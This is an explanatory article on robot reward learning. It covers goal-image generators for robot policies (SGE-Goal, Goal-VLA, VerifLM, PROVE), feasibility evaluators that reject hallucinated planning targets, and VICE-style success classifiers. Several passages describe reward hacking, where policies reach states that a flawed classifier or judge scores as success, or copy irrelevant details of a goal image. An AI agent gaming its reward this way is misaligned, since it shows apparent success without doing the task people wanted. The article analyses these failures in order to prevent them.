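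Even with real pictures of the finished task, the agent wiped away only 22 marks and pushed the cube to its target in 30% of attempts. Since these goal images were correct, most of the shortfall on these two tasks must come from the discriminators or the learning algorithm.

InstructPix2Pix often changed the colours of the whole scene. A discriminator can then separate the two sets of images by colour alone, and the arm cannot change the colour of the room. This may be why the agent learned almost nothing from those images, although Gao and colleagues did not test that explanation.

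LfVoid's edits also contained errors. Objects changed shape or colour, backgrounds changed, moved objects came out too large, and the generator sometimes linked a word to the wrong object. When the instruction was to pick up a bottle, the generator stretched the robot's arm instead of bending its joints, so the robot could not match the image however long it trained.

Gao and colleagues trained discriminators on edited photographs of real scenes but did not train a policy on a real robot. They used the discriminators to score five successful attempts at each task, and the reward rose almost steadily during these attempts. This is useful, but a reward that rises during successes can still be high for some failures.

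### One robot, nine sources of images

Image generators have improved greatly since 2023, and robotics researchers often choose between them using general measures of editing quality. Chatterjee and colleagues tested whether generators that edit images better also produce more useful goal images. They froze a robot's policy and changed only the source of its goal images, so that any differences in success would come from the images.

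Their main tests used CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with 34 tasks such as moving blocks and opening drawers. They combined tasks into chains of one to five steps. In a chain, the generator edits its own previous image instead of a new photograph, so a mistake in the first image carries over to the rest. They ran two existing policies, GR-MG and GHIL-Glue, and a third that they fine-tuned from the Octo model. All three learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

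Chatterjee and colleagues were also testing a generator of their own, SGE-Goal, which adds training to a small open image editor. SGE-Goal first marks where the object is now. It then predicts a second mark for where the object will end up, and only then draws the goal image. During training, it pays a penalty for changes outside the two marked regions:

penalty = average of [(new image − original image) × (1 − M)]²

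where M is 1 inside either region and 0 elsewhere. If the instruction is to open a drawer, redrawing the drawer costs nothing under this penalty, but removing a glass from the cabinet does.

The table shows results on CALVIN. The quality score comes from I2I-Bench, a general benchmark for image editors. An automatic evaluator built by Chatterjee and colleagues measured how often the images showed the right object, showed the right final state and looked photorealistic. The success rates are for GR-MG.

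| Source of goal images | Quality score | Right object | Right final state | Photorealistic | Success, one step | Success, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGE-Goal (on FLUX.1 Kontext) | 0.616 | 36% | 46% | 43% | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.707 | 35% | 46% | 69% | 63.3% | 4.4% |
| Clover | 0.606 | 32% | 36% | 1% | 63.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.716 | 32% | 29% | 66% | 60.2% | 3.4% |
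| Qwen Image Edit | 0.642 | 26% | 40% | 71% | 59.4% | 2.2% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext without extra training | 0.449 | 13% | 15% | 40% | 50.3% | 2.6% |

When given real pictures of the finished step, GR-MG succeeded in 73.6% of one-step tasks, so SGE-Goal's images were practically as useful as real ones. GR-MG's success rate with SGE-Goal's images was about 10 percentage points higher than with Gemini's on one-step tasks, and seven times as high on five-step tasks.

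The small unwanted changes Gemini makes may build up as it edits its own images. If every step in a chain succeeded independently at the one-step rate, SGE-Goal would complete 0.731⁵ ≈ 21% of five-step chains and Gemini 0.633⁵ ≈ 10%. SGE-Goal did better than that and Gemini did worse, which is consistent with this explanation, though the comparison is not exact because the tasks in long chains may differ from the single ones.

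The factor of seven is specific to GR-MG. With GHIL-Glue, the one-step rates were 29.2% for SGE-Goal and 13.2% for Gemini, and GHIL-Glue completed no five-step chains with images from any source.

### A high rating for the wrong picture

Chatterjee and colleagues ranked the nine sources by each property of their images and compared each ranking with the ranking by GR-MG's success. A *rank correlation* of 1 means that two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Averaged over chain lengths, the correlation with success was 0.92 for choosing the right object, 0.90 for showing the right final state, and 0.25 for photorealism. In the one-step tasks, the correlation for photorealism was 0.03. The clearest example is Clover, whose images almost never looked photorealistic but led to the same one-step success rate as Gemini's.

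The quality score is therefore a misspecified proxy, because it measures the image quality of an edit, while the robot needs an image that shows the right result. Suppose the robot has to open the middle drawer. One generator draws the top drawer open with perfect lighting, and another draws the middle drawer open with smudged edges. A judge of image quality may well prefer the first image, but a robot that follows it will open the wrong drawer.

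Switching from SGE-Goal to GPT Image 1.5 for its higher quality score (0.716 rather than 0.616) would lower one-step success from 73.1% to 60.2%. If we treat each generator and the frozen robot as one policy, this is the kind of switch that makes a proxy hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues.

A bad goal image can also be worse than none. GR-MG succeeded in 59.0% of one-step tasks from the written instruction alone, but in only 50.3% when it also received images from FLUX.1 Kontext without extra training. In *GIFT*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect with CogACT, another policy that learned from demonstrations. Without goal images, CogACT stacked one block on another in 15% of attempts. After they fine-tuned it to use goal images, it succeeded in 41% with images from their generator but in none with images from the older generator SuSIE.

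The damage from a bad goal image depends on what other information the policy receives. When Chatterjee and colleagues gave their Octo policy only a goal image, one-step success varied by 20 points between the nine sources. When they added the written instruction, it varied by only 4, because the policy largely ignored the image. GR-MG received the instruction in the main tests and was still sensitive to the image, so a correct instruction is not always enough to protect against a bad image.

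### How far the explanation goes

Chatterjee and colleagues' data don't quite support their claim that choosing the right object and final state governs success "almost entirely". On CALVIN, Gemini came within about a percentage point of SGE-Goal on both properties, which seems far too small a difference to explain success rates of 4.4% and 30.9%. A rank correlation hides this mismatch because it gives small and large leads the same weight.

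Another factor probably matters in long chains, and unwanted changes to the scene are a good candidate. The correlation between the evaluator's measure of unrelated colour changes and success had a magnitude of 0.65 to 0.87, depending on the policy. Oddly, only 36% of SGE-Goal's images passed the check for the right object, even though the robot succeeded in 73% of tasks. The check may be too strict, or the written instruction may have made up for some of the wrong images.

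Overall quality scores are still somewhat useful for choosing a generator. Their correlation with success was about 0.67, both for I2I-Bench and for the evaluator that Chatterjee and colleagues built, so a generator with a very low score is probably a poor choice. The scores fail mainly at ranking the best generators. Even the researchers' own evaluator, which bases 60% of its score on whether the image shows the right object and final state, ranked Gemini first.

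SGE-Goal also had the advantage of training on about 22,000 examples from CALVIN, while Chatterjee and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT Image 1.5 without further training. Familiarity with the benchmark does not fully explain the gap, because ordinary fine-tuning without the two marked regions raised FLUX.1 Kontext's one-step success by only 0.4 points. But the comparison does not show that a small generator would beat a large one if both had the same training. Google and OpenAI now have newer image models, so the gap may have changed.

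### Gemini's lead on SIMPLER-Bridge

The order changed on a second benchmark, SIMPLER-Bridge, designed so that success in simulation would predict success on a real robot arm. Gemini 3 Pro Image led with 12.5%, followed by two versions of SGE-Goal at 10.4% and 8.3%. SuSIE reached 7.3%, and GPT Image 1.5 scored 2.1%.

Each source had only 96 attempts, so these figures represent 12, 10, 8, 7 and 2 successes. Gemini's two extra successes are weak evidence that it is better than SGE-Goal, and SGE-Goal's lead over SuSIE is also too small to mean much.

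Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training on web images helps it with real textures and everyday objects such as carrots. Gemini also showed the right final state more often than SGE-Goal, in 56% of images compared with 45% for the better version of SGE-Goal, but it chose the right object less often. Photorealism again had almost no correlation with success (0.02). Qwen Image Edit was nearly as photorealistic as Gemini and succeeded in three attempts.

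All the success rates are low, perhaps because the test gave the GHIL-Glue policy one image of the final result for each task, whereas it had learned to follow a series of images showing the near future. Fang and colleagues list 31.9% for the full SuSIE system on the same four tasks, more than four times its result here.

It is also unclear how well these findings apply to reinforcement learning agents. In one of SGE-Goal's failed images, the target block stayed in place and only the arm changed. An agent rewarded for matching that image could earn the maximum reward just by copying the arm's pose.

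Photorealism could also matter more for such an agent than it did here, because slightly wrong lighting or a smudged background may change a reward based on visual distance.

### Redrawing the image before acting

*Goal-VLA* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) checks the goal image before the robot moves. A VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first expands the instruction with details from the scene, and an image generator from the same family makes the goal image from it. The system then cuts the target object out of this image and lays it, partly transparent, over the original photograph. The VLM inspects the overlay and, if the object is in the wrong place, rewrites the prompt for the generator to try again.

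The overlay is useful because it shows the object's new position against the real scene, without any changes the generator made to the background. After the check, the system works out how far the object must move and turn, and a *motion planner* calculates a path for the arm. The planner is ordinary geometry software, so no policy learns to match the image.

Machine Heart's article about the system, *Goal-VLA*, reports a success rate of around 60%, both in simulation and on a real arm. That figure is for the whole system, so it does not show how much the redrawing contributed.

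Redrawing does not help with the VLM's systematic errors, such as mistaking the top drawer for the middle one. The published algorithm also has a gap, because if no image passes before the attempts run out, the system continues with the last one.

### Testing the picture in a simulator

A VLM can also approve an image that looks right but is physically impossible. *VerifLM* (Chen, Chen and Chou, 2026) therefore treats the edited image as a first proposal and tests it in a physics simulator.

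Suppose the task is to stand a plate in a rack. VerifLM uses an image generator to draw the finished scene, then estimates the plate's position relative to the rack. Using the relative position helps because the generator sometimes shifts the camera or the whole rack. A VLM then flags the parts of the estimate that look doubtful. If the height seems right but the plate is facing the wrong way, the system keeps the height almost fixed and tries a wide range of rotations.

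The VLM also writes a short test for success, which can require the plate to touch the rack, forbid contact with other objects and limit how far the plate may drift under gravity. The simulator tries up to 2,000 positions and keeps those that pass. The VLM then picks the position that best fits the instruction, and a motion planner moves the arm.

Chen, Chen and Chou tested nine household tasks with 24 trials each. Positions taken straight from the edited image met the criteria for success in 84 of 216 trials (39%). With the search and the simulator, this rose to 160 (74%), and a real arm completed 155. Goal-VLA reached 102 in the same comparison. The gain was largest where small errors matter most. Correct positions rose from 0 to 13 out of 24 for putting two plates in a rack, but only from 19 to 22 for putting a mug on a plate.

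The image generator caused only some of the errors. In one example, it lengthened a branch of a mug rack, and the software that estimates depth then placed the mug too far from the branch, an error that a perfect image would not have prevented.

These results relied on accurate 3D models of the objects. Without them, VerifLM has to reconstruct each object from a single photograph with depth measurements, and it may get the size, weight or friction wrong. It therefore tests every position in 27 simulated worlds, which combine three sizes for each of the two objects with three guesses about their physical properties, and ranks positions higher if they pass in more worlds. The real arm succeeded in 130 of 216 trials with this method, compared with 92 when VerifLM tested positions in only one world.

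The simulator can rule out a plate that falls over, but it can't determine what the person wanted. In a smaller test with 12 trials per task, Chen, Chen and Chou replaced the VLM's success test with a general one that checked only for stability and overlapping objects. On the task of putting a mug on a plate, the result fell from 11 successes to 5. Many stable positions were not the one the person had asked for. The simulator therefore helps mostly with feasibility errors, and a person or another system still has to judge whether the goal matches the request.

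### Using the picture to write the test

*PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a generated image to help judge whether a robot has completed a task, not as a goal for the robot to match. Before it receives the result, it writes the conditions for success, first from the instruction, then with pictures of the starting scene and the target object, and finally with a generated image of the finished task. It then checks those conditions against real camera frames, without using the generated image.

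For example, a judge given only the instruction to put something in a cabinet may also require the robot to shut the door. A picture of the starting scene shows that the door was already open, so PROVE can drop that condition. The generated image helps specify where the object should rest and what should support it.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on 6,500 attempts at 65 kitchen actions in the RoboCasa365 simulator, using human verdicts as the standard. Every version of the judge in the table received the instruction and the final camera frames.

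| Extra information for the judge | Agreement with people | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 17.0% | 17.8% |
| Starting scene and target object | 87.9% | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| The same, plus a goal image for writing the conditions (PROVE) | 96.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| The same, with the goal image shown again during checking | 90.4% | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Starting scene and target object, with a goal image only during checking | 83.3% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

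Two human annotators agreed with each other on 95.4% of a sample, so PROVE matches human verdicts about as well as another person would. The simulator's own success checks matched human verdicts on only 69.1% of attempts. In one case, the checks counted a mug lying on its side under a coffee machine as a success.

Showing PROVE the goal image again during checking made it reject more successes and accept more than twice as many failures. The judge that saw a goal image only during checking accepted somewhat fewer failures than it did without one (14.0% instead of 18.0%), but it rejected more than twice as many successes. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the image leads judges to penalise other valid results and distracts them from the real frames. The first effect would explain why both judges rejected more successes, but not why PROVE accepted more failures. PROVE may partly confuse the success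 in the drawing with the result in the camera frames.

PROVE takes about ten seconds to judge each attempt, which is slow for reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained a faster model, PROVE-Lite, to reproduce PROVE's verdicts from only the instruction and the final frames. Its verdicts match people's on 91.2% of attempts. Without the starting scene, however, it can't reliably judge whether an attempt followed an instruction such as "turn the heat down".

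As a reward, PROVE-Lite gives partial credit:

R = 0.8 × S + 0.2 × C

S is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and C measures how close the final state came to meeting the conditions. An attempt that leaves the door slightly ajar has an S of 0 and a C of 0.7, so the robot earns 0.14. A failure cannot earn more than 0.2, so a near miss is always worth much less than a success.

Lyu and colleagues used this reward with PPO to improve an existing policy on 15 tasks, raising its success rate from 50.2% to 56.6%. The rate reached 52.0% when the reward came from the simulator's own checks instead, and 54.6% when it came from PROVE-Lite's verdicts without partial credit. The goal image can affect the policy only through the labels that PROVE-Lite learned from, so the robot earns no reward for copying irrelevant details of the image.

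However, PROVE also judged the final policies. PROVE-Lite had learned to copy PROVE's verdicts, including some of its mistakes, so a policy that exploited a shared mistake would appear to have improved. PROVE's high agreement with people makes this less likely to explain the whole gain, but that agreement was measured on attempts by a different policy, which had not trained on PROVE-Lite's reward. Human verdicts on the trained policies would show how much of the 6.4-point gain is real.

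## Targets the agent cannot reach

VerifLM checks a generated goal in a physics simulator, but many agents have no simulator and must learn from experience which goals they cannot reach. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied agents that invent their own intermediate goals and sometimes plan a route through a state they can never reach. They added a small network that estimates how many steps it would take to reach a proposed goal, so that the agent can reject the impossible ones.

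### Planning with invented states

These agents have a *generator*, a learned model that proposes *targets*. A target is a state or set of states for the agent to reach, such as the next waypoint on a route. The agent estimates the value of each target and heads for the one with the highest estimate. Its true reward is for finishing the task, and the targets are only steps towards finishing it.

The value of a target is

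reward collected on the way + γᴰ × V(final state)

where D is the number of steps the attempt takes, γ is the discount factor and V is the return the agent can expect from the state where the attempt ends. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the target or runs out of time. If the target is unreachable, the attempt ends somewhere else, but many planners still use V(target), the value of a state the agent will never be in. If the state cannot exist at all, V(target) has no correct value, because no future follows from it. The network outputs a number anyway.

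### Sword, shield and monster

Zhao and colleagues built a small grid game to study the problem. The agent moves one square at a time and has to find a sword and a shield, then defeat a monster. Stepping into lava ends the game, and so does approaching the monster without both items. The agent can't put down an item it has picked up, so some moves are irreversible.

A generator can propose three kinds of target in this game:

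| Kind of target | Example in the game | Drawer equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | The agent has neither item, and the target shows it holding the sword. | The middle drawer is open. |
| Non-existent | The agent stands on a square surrounded by lava, or is missing from the grid. | The drawer is out farther than its rails allow. |
| Real but unreachable from here | The agent has the sword, and the target shows it without the sword. | The glass stands on the cabinet after the arm has smashed it. |

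Zhao and colleagues call the last two kinds *hallucinated targets*. The agent can never reach a non-existent target, but whether it can reach a real one depends on its current state. A picture of the agent with only the shield is a sensible target at the start of the game but an impossible one after the agent picks up the sword, so inspecting the picture alone cannot reveal this kind of error.

### How one impossible target misleads a plan

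Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has both items and the monster is 30 steps away by a safe route around a lava field. Defeating the monster earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95, so the safe route is worth 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

The generator now proposes a target in which the agent stands in the middle of the lava field, on a square with lava on all four sides, so the agent cannot safely enter or leave it. But the square is close to both the agent's current position and the monster, so a poorly trained network may estimate six steps to the target and six more to the monster. The plan through the lava then appears to be worth 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, and the agent prefers it to the safe route. The agent may step into the lava and lose, or wait at the edge until the time for reaching the target runs out.

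If the agent correctly estimated its chance of reaching the target as zero, it would multiply the value of everything beyond the target by zero. The plan through the lava would then have no value, and the agent would choose the safe route.

Impossible targets can do a lot of damage even when they are rare. In the experiments, about 3% of the generator's proposals were non-existent states and about 5% were real but unreachable, so an agent choosing from 24 proposals would have about two impossible ones on average. This is another case of the optimiser's curse, because one overly favourable estimate is enough for the agent to choose an impossible target.

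### Learning how many steps a target takes

Zhao and colleagues add a network called a *feasibility evaluator*. It takes the current state and a target, and outputs a histogram of how many steps the agent would need. For example, it may give a 70% chance of arriving in four steps and put the other 30% in the last bin, which covers very long journeys and targets the agent never reaches. Summing the bins up to a time limit gives the chance of arriving within that limit.

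The evaluator learns from recorded steps. If the agent moved from state s to state s′, the estimate for s moves towards

D(s, target) ← 1 + D(s′, target)

where D(s′, target) is 0 if s′ matches the target, and infinite if the game ended in s′ without matching it.

Suppose every estimate starts at 8 steps. If the target is reachable, some recorded step eventually lands on it, so the estimate for the square before it falls towards 1. The estimate for the square before that falls towards 2, and so on back along the path. If the target is impossible to reach, no step ever lands on it, so nothing lowers the estimates. Even if nobody labels the target as impossible, each square's estimate moves towards its neighbour's plus one, rising from 8 to 9 to 10 until it reaches the top of the range.

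The histogram had only 16 bins, so the evaluator could not distinguish a very distant target from an impossible one. This is acceptable for an agent that can choose a nearer waypoint, but it would be a problem for an agent given only a single image of the end of a long task.

Zhao and colleagues prove that when a target is a set of states, the impossible ones make no difference. The target is out of reach only if every state in the set is impossible. A target such as "the drawer open by any amount" would therefore remain reachable even if some of the amounts were impossible.

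### Why reached targets are not enough

The evaluator's training data come partly from *hindsight relabelling*. When an agent aims for one state but reaches another, the system stores the attempt as though the second state had been the target. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) describes this as letting the agent "learn from failure". GoalLadder instead relabels attempts with its current top-rated image, whether or not the agent reached it.

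Hindsight relabelling is an efficient way to learn about reachable targets. But if the system always picks a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt, every training example has a finite answer, and the network gets no examples of unreachable targets. When the generator proposes the square surrounded by lava, the network returns a small number, as it would for the reachable squares that resemble it. More training of the same kind does not help, because it only adds more reached targets.

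A filter for impossible targets can fail in the same way as the planner that relies on it. Skipper, one of the agents in the experiments, already estimated whether it could reach its targets and still chose impossible ones. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026) keeps only generated subgoals whose estimated value is above a threshold. This works only if the estimates are also reliable for states the agent has never visited.

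Zhao and colleagues add two other sources of targets:

- **The generator's own proposals.** The system pairs a recorded step with a target that the generator has just produced, so the evaluator trains on the same kinds of impossible target that it will meet in planning.
- **States from other attempts at the same task.** In one attempt the agent may have picked up the shield first, and in another the sword. Pairing a sword-only state from one with a shield-only target from the other teaches the evaluator that the agent cannot get from one to the other.

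In the main experiments, half of the targets came from the same attempt, a quarter from other attempts and a quarter from the generator. The same-attempt targets kept the largest share because accurate estimates matter most for nearby states.

### Tests on new grids

Zhao and colleagues trained their agents on 50 grids of 12 by 12 squares for 1.5 million steps, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. They tested the agents on 80 new grids with four densities of lava. In each test game, the agent started far from the monster and had neither item. The grids were small enough that the researchers could calculate the true distance to every target and measure the evaluator's errors directly.

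Skipper builds a map of proposed waypoints and searches it for the best route. Adding the evaluator made Skipper's estimates for both kinds of impossible target significantly more accurate. Skipper also chose such targets less often and succeeded more often on the new grids.

LEAP, another agent, plans a single chain of subgoals, so one impossible subgoal ruins the whole plan. It searches for the shortest chain by improving a population of 512 candidates over ten rounds, and this search can easily favour an impossible shortcut. LEAP failed so often on the full-sized grids that Zhao and colleagues tested it on 8-by-8 grids instead. There, the evaluator reduced impossible subgoals and improved success on new grids. The improvement was larger in a second game where the agent starts with both items, so non-existent states are the only kind of impossible target.

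Some of the improvement may come from more accurate distance estimates rather than from rejecting targets. On the 8-by-8 grids, LEAP did best with a training mix that left out targets from other attempts, although those examples are the best for learning which moves are irreversible. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this mix gave more accurate distances to *reachable* targets. A run with the extra training data but without the rejections would help separate the two effects.

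The third agent, Dyna, uses its generator differently, imagining single steps and learning from them as though they had happened. Aminmansour et al. (2024) warn in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* that if the agent updates the value of a real state towards the value of an imagined one, an error about the imagined state can change its real behaviour. Zhao and colleagues cancelled the update whenever the evaluator gave the imagined state less than a 5% chance of being one step away. Dyna then performed significantly better on its training grids.

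### Costs and remaining errors

The evaluator is a small three-layer network, so checking a proposal takes little compute. Running the generator during the evaluator's training and replacing rejected targets take more. An agent whose targets are all rejected has to generate more or explore at random. Generating more targets takes little time in a grid game, but it could be slow with an image generator that needs several seconds per picture.

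The evaluator reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and its sources of training data involved a trade-off. A larger share of generator proposals made the evaluator better at recognising non-existent states, but seemed to worsen Skipper's estimates for reachable targets in the sword-and-shield game. Rejecting a good target can also be dangerous, because the agent may choose a riskier one instead.

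The main weakness of the evidence is its reliance on grid environments. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis by Zhao (2025), lists this among its limitations, along with the small number of agents tested. Zhao and colleagues also tested the evaluator on Atari games with DreamerV2, an agent that plans in a compressed version of the screen image, but the gain after 100,000 steps was negligible. They suspect that DreamerV2's representations were still changing too much for the evaluator to keep up, but they lacked the computing power for longer runs.

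Images also complicate the more basic task of checking whether the agent has reached a target. On a grid, a program can test whether two states are identical. Two camera images almost never are, so for DreamerV2 the researchers had to define how similar two states must be to count as the same. Errors in measuring the distance between states can make the evaluator misjudge whether a target is feasible. If the rule is too loose, a shut drawer with the arm in the right pose counts as an open one, and the evaluator rates the goal as easy to reach. If the rule is too strict, no states match and the evaluator rejects every target.

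*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) avoids the matching rule. It trains a network to estimate how to undo noise added to real next states. The size of the network's correction to another model's predicted next state then indicates how suspicious that prediction is. On two simulated navigation tasks with image-based states, this detected bad predictions with an AUROC of up to 0.80, so even at its best it would rank a valid prediction as more suspicious than a bad one in about one pair in five. The network trains only on real transitions, but the added noise gives it examples of invalid states, which addresses the blind spot described above. It tests only whether one state could directly follow another, so it could not check a goal image that is hundreds of steps away.

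### Rejecting proposals or remembering places

GoalLadder takes all its candidates from the robot's own camera, so it needs no evaluator to rule out non-existent states. However, the agent cannot aim for anything it has not already found. Remembered frames are also of little use in a new scene. On an unfamiliar grid, an agent limited to remembered states would have no waypoints to choose from, whereas a generator can propose some immediately.

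A state that the agent has visited may also be unreachable now, which is why states from other attempts are useful for training the evaluator. When the task is to sweep a cube into a hole, GoalLadder's target might for a time show the cube at the edge of the hole. If the arm then pushes the cube in and can't get it out, the agent can't reach the target for the rest of the episode and may get less reward for finishing the task. The mistake should be temporary, because the VLM can rank a frame with the cube in the hole above the target once it is shown one.

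Generators have the opposite weakness. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found that models that predict future scenes make errors mostly where their training data are thin, in the unfamiliar situations where a generated goal would be most useful. Steering generated subgoals more strongly toward the final goal can make the problem worse. In *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when this steering was too strong, the subgoals moved away from the training data, fewer of them were valid or reachable, and the agent succeeded less often.

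An evaluator cannot fully remove this trade-off, because it measures what the agent's current policy can reach. For an arm that has never opened a drawer, a picture of an open drawer is as unreachable as a picture of a drawer pulled past the end of its rails. A strict evaluator might reject both, which would remove the generator's main advantage over GoalLadder. Zhao and colleagues' agents could learn the difference from 50 related grids, but a robot that practises on one cabinet has much less data to learn from.

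### Reachable but wrong

Neither approach checks whether the target is what the person wanted. The robot in *CriticHack* sometimes opened the upper drawer even before reinforcement learning, so an evaluator would correctly rate this outcome as reachable. If the middle drawer were stiff, the evaluator would rate opening the wrong drawer as the more feasible goal.

Zhao argues in the thesis that rejecting targets also reduces goal misgeneralisation. This is true when the wrong goal is impossible, but wrong goals that the agent can reach are more worrying.

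In the sword-and-shield game, the true reward for defeating the monster determines which reachable targets are worth pursuing. GoalLadder's agent has no such reward, so even if every impossible picture were removed, the choice between the middle drawer and the upper one would still depend on the VLM's ratings.

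## VICE and active queries: letting a person correct the goal

The simplest way to find out which drawer a person wants open is to ask them. Researchers made such questions part of robot training in 2018 and 2019, well before VLMs could judge a robot's progress. The person photographed the finished task, a classifier learned to recognise it, and its output became the reward. Policies then learned to reach states that the classifier wrongly scored as successes. To correct this, researchers trained the classifier to treat the robot's own recent states as failures, and asked the person about the states with the highest scores. Some newer systems ask a VLM instead, which saves labour but makes the correction less independent.

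### A classifier as the reward

A *success classifier* takes a camera image s and outputs p(y = 1 | s), the probability that the task is complete. It learns from example images of successes and failures. The reward at each step is the logarithm of its output:

reward = log p(y = 1 | s)

An image rated 0.99 gives a reward of −0.01, one rated 0.5 gives −0.69, and one rated 0.01 gives −4.6. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that this reward often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, so the robot gets some guidance before its first success.

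Unlike a single goal image, a set of photographs can also show several acceptable results. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf, and the photographs showed the book in more than one slot. The trained robot usually chose the nearest slot.

The classifier is reliable only for images similar to its training images. Suppose every failure in its training set shows the arm far from a shut drawer, and every success shows the arm beside an open one. The arm's position alone separates the two groups, so the classifier may give a score of 0.95 to an arm beside a shut drawer. Testing it on images like those in the training set would not reveal the mistake, but reinforcement learning searches for high scores and will probably find it. Singh and colleagues say that a fixed classifier avoids this problem only if the failure examples in its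 training set cover the whole range of possible states.

Newer models have the same limitation. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and concluded that a success judge can reject only the kinds of failure its negative examples cover, unless it checks the result against the instruction.

### The robot's own states as failures

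Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, introduced VICE, the method that LfVoid later adapted. It takes its negative examples from the policy. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, describe the training loop:

1. The policy trains on the classifier's current reward.
2. The system adds states that the policy reaches to the negative examples.
3. The classifier retrains on the original photographs and the enlarged set of negatives, which changes the reward.

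If the arm learns to hold a pose beside a shut drawer, such poses are labeled as failures in the next round, without anyone having to predict the mistake. Their score then falls, and the policy has to try something else.

VICE in effect revises the goal continually, because the states that earn a high reward change in every round even though the photographs stay the same. GoalLadder changes its target when a VLM prefers a new frame to the top-rated goal, whereas VICE lowers a state's score because the robot has reached it.

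Li and colleagues compare the training loop to a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Such training can stall when the second network becomes too good at telling them apart. Early in VICE training, every photograph shows an open drawer and none of the robot's images do, so the classifier can score everything the robot has done almost zero, whether it touched the handle or only waved in the air.

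*MURAL* deals with this by making the classifier less certain about unfamiliar states. In principle, it fits the classifier twice for each state, once with that state labelled a success and once with it labelled a failure, and compares the two results. Suppose the classifier learned about every state separately, and the robot had visited one of them n times, each time adding a negative example. With the success label added, the classifier would give the state a success probability of 1/(n + 1). With the failure label added, it would give failure a probability of 1. The combined estimate is

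p = (1/(n + 1)) / (1/(n + 1) + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

A new state therefore gets 1/2, and one the robot has visited eight times gets 1/10. A real network also generalises between similar images, so states that resemble the photographs keep a higher score. Li and colleagues report that the method solved navigation and manipulation tasks that earlier methods could not. It deliberately rewards unfamiliar states, where an ordinary classifier makes its worst mistakes. This works because the reward shrinks with each visit.

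### When successes count as failures

VICE adds the robot's states to the negative examples even when the robot has done the task. This hardly matters at first, because the robot almost never succeeds. But as the policy improves, more and more of the negative examples are states in which the robot has done the task.

Suppose an ideal classifier trains on equal numbers of photographs and robot images. If a state makes up a share q of the photographs and a share u of the robot's images, its score is

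p = q / (q + u)

Every photograph shows an open drawer, so q is 1 for that state:

| Share of the robot's images with the drawer open | Classifier's score for an open drawer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 100% | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The reward for success falls as the robot gets better at the task. An ideal classifier would still rank an open drawer above a shut one, because no photograph shows a shut drawer. But a real classifier can reduce its error further by using any other difference between the photographs and the robot's own images. If the person took the photographs in the morning, it may learn to give higher scores to images with morning light. VICE's full formula also corrects for how likely the policy is to choose each action, but it uses the same labels.

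*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) measured the damage from false negatives in GAIL, a related method that compares an agent's attempts with expert demonstrations. The agents followed written instructions in a grid world, such as going to a yellow key. When the researchers used the true reward to remove successful attempts from the negatives, the agents needed at most a tenth as much practice. The agents never received the true reward, so the improvement came from cleaner labels.

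Outside a simulator, that reward is usually unavailable. Żołna and colleagues therefore created negative examples by pairing attempts with the wrong instructions, and added further classifiers to stop the agent from exploiting the gaps this left. Success rates approached 100% on tasks where ordinary GAIL failed. The approach needs a range of tasks to draw instructions from. It may also teach only coarse distinctions, since Robometer was also trained on mismatched instructions and still confused the drawers in *CriticHack*.

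Another option is to stop labelling the robot's states as failures. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) treats them as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) keeps a mixed set of negatives but interprets the classifier's output differently. Its classifier C estimates whether an action will lead to success later. With suitable weights on the examples, C/(1 − C) equals the probability of future success. An action that is certain to succeed therefore gets C = 0.5, so treating C itself as the probability would give only a 50% chance of success.

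### Asking about the highest-rated state

In VICE, only the original photographs define success, so it needs a lot of them. Singh and colleagues put the usual number at around 50,000 for tasks with camera images. They reduced it by letting the robot ask questions during training, a method they call *reinforcement learning with active queries* (RAQ). At fixed intervals, the robot shows the person one image and asks whether the task is complete. The classifier then trains on the answer. The system chooses the image by

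k = argmax over t of log p(y = 1 | s_t)

where t runs over all steps since the last query. In other words, the robot asks about the unlabelled state that the classifier rates most likely to be a success.

A more common approach is to ask about the state the classifier is least sure of, with a score near 0.5. Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly. They argue that the classifier can be inaccurate in places as long as it doesn't give high scores to failures, because the policy is trained to seek high scores. Only a high-scoring state can be a false positive. Failures are also easy to collect, so asking about a doubtful state usually just adds another failure to the many the system already has.

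Suppose the robot has visited four states since the last query (the scores are invented):

| State | Score | Reward | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm at rest, drawer shut | 0.02 | −3.91 | Failure |
| Gripper near the handle, drawer shut | 0.50 | −0.69 | Failure |
| Drawer open, arm withdrawn | 0.70 | −0.36 | Success |
| Gripper hiding the front of a shut drawer | 0.95 | −0.05 | Failure |

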